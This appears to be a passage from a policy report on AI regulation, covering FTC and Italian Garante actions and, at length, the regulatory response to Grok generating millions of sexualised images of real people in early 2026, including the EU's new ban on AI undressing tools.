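The Trump administration has been warier of cases that restrict what AI products may do. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of earlier FTC investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. In December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, saying the original complaint had not shown a violation of Section 5. That month Trump told the FTC to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful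 outputs.

Children are the main exception. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to young users. It used its power to study an industry, which lets it compel answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Since May 2026 the FTC has also been able to enforce a federal law that requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent.

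Euronews' *Gli Stati USA citano OpenAI sulla sicurezza di ChatGPT prima dell'IPO* reported in June 2026 that several US states had subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT users. Five months later, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack.

### What these laws cannot reach

Regulators could use privacy and consumer law as soon as chatbots appeared. Italy's Garante restricted ChatGPT four months after its launch and DeepSeek two days after first questioning the company. The EU needed years to write the AI Act and prepare to enforce it. Privacy and consumer laws also cover small companies and specialised products that fall below the computing thresholds in the AI laws.

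Privacy and consumer law concern how a company treats people and their data. A developer that trained a model lawfully, described it honestly and sold it to someone who used it to attack a power station might have violated neither the GDPR nor the FTC's rules on deception. The Garante's questions to OpenAI concerned legal bases, notices and age checks, so it would have learned little from the answers about whether the model could write attack code.

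Unfairness law comes closer because it covers products that injure consumers, as the Rite Aid case shows. But the FTC must show actual or likely harm to consumers that outweighs the benefits, which is difficult when nobody has yet misused a dangerous ability. An official would need tests like UK AISI's to make that case.

### Whether the regulators went too far

Critics accused the Garante of overreach from the start. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called the emergency order hasty and poorly reasoned, and thought it missed the fundamental questions about AI and data protection. Cutting off a whole country was a severe response to faults that were largely missing notices and forms. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that the later fine also looks high beside the €20 million that the Garante imposed on Clearview AI, which collected billions of face images for surveillance.

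The Garante's reasons were nonetheless sound. OpenAI had released a product to the European public without settling basic questions about its use of personal data. The Cross-Border Data Forum has doubts about the amount of the fine but finds these failures hard to dispute. OpenAI fixed several of them within a month, so compliance was possible. The Garante could have set the same conditions with a short deadline and ordered a shutdown only if OpenAI missed it. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have moved as fast without losing the Italian market.

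The charge of overreach is weaker against the order on DeepSeek, which had denied that European law applied to it. In that case, the Garante had too little power. It told Longo that it cannot enforce its decisions unless it can block unlawful services, and it was considering asking Parliament for a law allowing this. Such a law would make its orders effective against companies with no European office, but it would also make mistaken orders more harmful. The Court of Rome took more than a year to decide OpenAI's appeal, so users would need a much faster way to get a blocked service reviewed.

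## Grok's sexualised images: many regulators acting on one model

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok nationwide in January 2026, after the chatbot had posted huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people on X, Elon Musk's social network. Italy's Garante wants the power to block online services in the same way. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California also opened cases in January, each under a different law.

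### How Grok made the images

Grok has a public account on X. Users could ask it to alter a photograph, including one of a stranger, and the account posted the result publicly. An "edit image" button made this easier. It appeared just before Christmas 2025, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, or on December 29, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

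Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Demand surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok's account made more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

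They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in 11 days. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

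CCDH's figure of 3 million covers more than fake nudes. It includes images of people in swimwear or underwear, and CCDH did not look at the original photos or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Even so, the scale was new. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023.

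### What the authorities and the company did

| Date in 2026 | Authorities | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | Paris prosecutors extend a criminal investigation of X to Grok's sexual deepfakes | |
| January 5 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives X until January 9 to explain itself | |
| January 8–9 | The European Commission orders X to preserve data about Grok | X limits image editing through Grok's account to paying users |
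| January 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act | |
| January 14 | California's Attorney General opens an investigation | xAI announces limits on editing for all users |
| January 16 | California sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter | |
| January 23 | Malaysia lifts its block | |
| January 26 | The Commission opens an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA) | |
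| February 1 | Indonesia lifts its block, with conditions | |
| February 3 | Britain's privacy regulator opens an investigation of X and xAI | |
| March 26 | An Amsterdam court bans Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands | |
| October 14 | Ofcom narrows its investigation | X has by now fixed a fault in its age checks |

India's technology ministry also warned X about obscene images of women and minors. Ministry officials said X "accepted its mistake" and promised stronger safeguards, according to BABL AI's *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok*.

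### Which action caused which change

X put image editing behind a paywall before any country had blocked Grok and before Ofcom opened its formal investigation, but French prosecutors and Malaysia's communications regulator were already investigating. Those inquiries or Ofcom's deadline may have influenced the timing, but victims and journalists were also protesting, and the dates don't show how much each mattered. The paywall sharply reduced the number of images, but paying users could still make more, and Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* reports that similar editing was still available through Grok's own website.

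xAI's January 14 limits followed two national blocks and the start of Ofcom's investigation, any of which could have prompted them. California announced its investigation the same day, which left xAI little time to design a response. The cease-and-desist letter and the Commission's investigation came too late to have caused the limits.

The design of the limits is better evidence of xAI's motives than the dates are. xAI blocked some requests only in places where such images are illegal, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). A company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to vary the rules by country, so legal risk probably influenced xAI. This doesn't identify which regulator it feared most.

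The blocks gave Indonesia and Malaysia leverage over xAI. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) reports that some bans ended after new safety measures. But xAI had announced its worldwide limits before either country restored access, so it may have conceded little more to get the blocks lifted.

The clearest case of a regulator's action leading to a change at X concerned age checks, not undressing. Ofcom found that some account holders could see age-restricted pornography on X without proving they were adults. X fixed the fault at once when Ofcom reported it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

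The January changes were also incomplete. Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and users of the separate app and website could still make sexual images in private. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample remained on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

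### Where the cases stand

#### Britain

Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. By October, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X. It paused its questions about child users to concentrate on illegal content, and promised another update by the end of the year.

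The Online Safety Act has a large gap because it mainly covers services on which people share content with each other or search the web. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, even though users could make the same images with Grok on X, which the Act does cover. Ofcom could still examine whether xAI kept children away from pornography on the standalone service.

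Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information, and in February and March its researchers planned to test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. This kind of testing after release does not need the developer's consent. Ofcom has not published any results, so the best public evidence about the images comes from journalists and campaigners.

#### The European Union

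The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess each year how their services could spread illegal content or cause other serious harm, and to reduce those risks. They must also send the Commission a separate assessment before they introduce a feature that could critically change those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X met these requirements for Grok, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

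*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that every version of Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to belong in X's reports, though X might argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle's conclusion seems right for the Grok account that posts on X and the Grok button beside pictures there.

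The Commission had not decided the Grok case by December 3. Its earlier DSA case against X took two years to produce a €120 million fine for breaches of transparency rules. X is challenging that fine, and the US government has joined its side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. While the Grok case is open, national DSA regulators can't act on the same suspected breaches, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. A slow investigation in Brussels therefore also delays Ireland's regulator.

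#### California and the Netherlands

California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on state public decency laws and a deepfake pornography law that was then two weeks old. A month after his letter, Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. No state settlement, fine or lawsuit over the images appears to have become public since.

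The firmest order came from a private lawsuit. Offlimits, a Dutch group that fights online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were too slow (Jahangir, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, 2026). The defendants pointed to their new safeguards, but the group had used Grok to make a video of an undressed person shortly before the hearing (The Brussels Times, *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*, 2026).

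The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant that disobeyed. It also barred X from offering Grok on the platform while Grok could still produce the forbidden images. IRIS Merlin puts the cap on penalties at €10 million, which a defendant would reach after 100 days. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives. No penalty payment appears to have been made public.

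Other cases continue. French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. In the United States, private plaintiffs accuse xAI of leaving out standard safeguards. The British privacy regulator has not announced a finding.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

European lawmakers used the Digital Omnibus, the amendment to the AI Act, to ban AI systems that make such images. The European Parliament backed the idea by 569 votes to 45 on the day of the Dutch ruling, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic images, video or audio that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent.

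A company may not offer a system in the EU if producing this material is its purpose. It also may not offer a general system if three things are true:

- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from it.
- They can do so without significant technical modification.
- The company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it sees or hears about.

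The safeguards could include filters, refusal training, and a way for victims to report images. A professional user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed this test whenever it exposed someone's intimate parts, because users needed only a plain request. But the European Parliament and Council explain in the regulation's preamble that it excludes partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts. The ban would therefore not cover many of the bikini pictures, although X's own January rule forbids them. The DSA and privacy law can still apply to those pictures.

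Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the AI Act's percentage for model developers. The AI Office enforces the ban against Grok both on X and elsewhere, so the EU avoids the gap Britain has between the two versions. National authorities handle most smaller tools. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, victims can also complain or go directly to court.

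On the first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep banned apps from spreading. This is a sensible start because a small website run from outside Europe may ignore a regulator but still needs customers to find it. A day later, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

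Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only better enforcement of the laws it had. Existing law was probably enough for Grok's account on X. But the DSA regulates platforms, so it does little about a private tool that never posts anything. Euronews (2026) notes that no single EU law had specifically prohibited such tools.

### Free speech

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that sharing an intimate image of someone without consent is already a crime in Britain, and that Ofcom examines whether X has adequate systems but does not order it to remove particular posts. Musk's accusation that the British government wants "any excuse" for censorship, reported in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, is therefore weak when applied to Ofcom's investigation.

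This argument has more force against national blocks, which also cut off people who used Grok lawfully. Ofcom says that blocking a site could affect freedom of expression and that the law sets a high bar for doing so. Indonesia and Malaysia reduced this harm by blocking only Grok and ending the blocks within about three weeks. Blocking X would have cut off far more people who had nothing to do with the images.

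The EU ban is fairly narrow. It leaves out cartoons, images of people who don't exist and anything the person shown has agreed to. Musk's bikini picture would be lawful, and so would similar satire about a politician. The greater risk is that cautious companies will refuse lawful requests for fear of a large fine.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated systems, warned during the drafting that the ban could punish open-source developers for other people's misuse. The final text partly addresses this concern by taking into account how a developer releases its system and excluding misuse that needs significant technical changes. Developers and officials may still disagree about what counts as significant, since removing safeguards from an open model can be easy. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

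### Whether a review before release would have caught it

A voluntary review like CAISI's could easily have missed the problem. Its tests concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, and they cover the model, while much of the harm here came from the product around it. X put the editing tool beside people's photographs and let Grok publish the results to a huge audience. A company can add a tool like that without releasing a new model.

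A review of the feature itself would have found the problem quickly. Offlimits showed the Amsterdam court that Grok could turn photos of clothed women into topless images, according to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non consensual nudes*. xAI could have run the same check, though its safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle argues that the company left out or removed safeguards to gain speed, edginess and market value. If so, a reviewer without power to delay the launch would have had to persuade xAI to give up some of those gains.

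The DSA gave the Commission a way to step in earlier. Its officials had asked X about Grok in September 2025, after the chatbot posted antisemitic content, according to IT-Online. If the editing feature was as risky as it now appears, X had to send the Commission an assessment before launching it. The Commission could have demanded that assessment on launch day, without testing the model.
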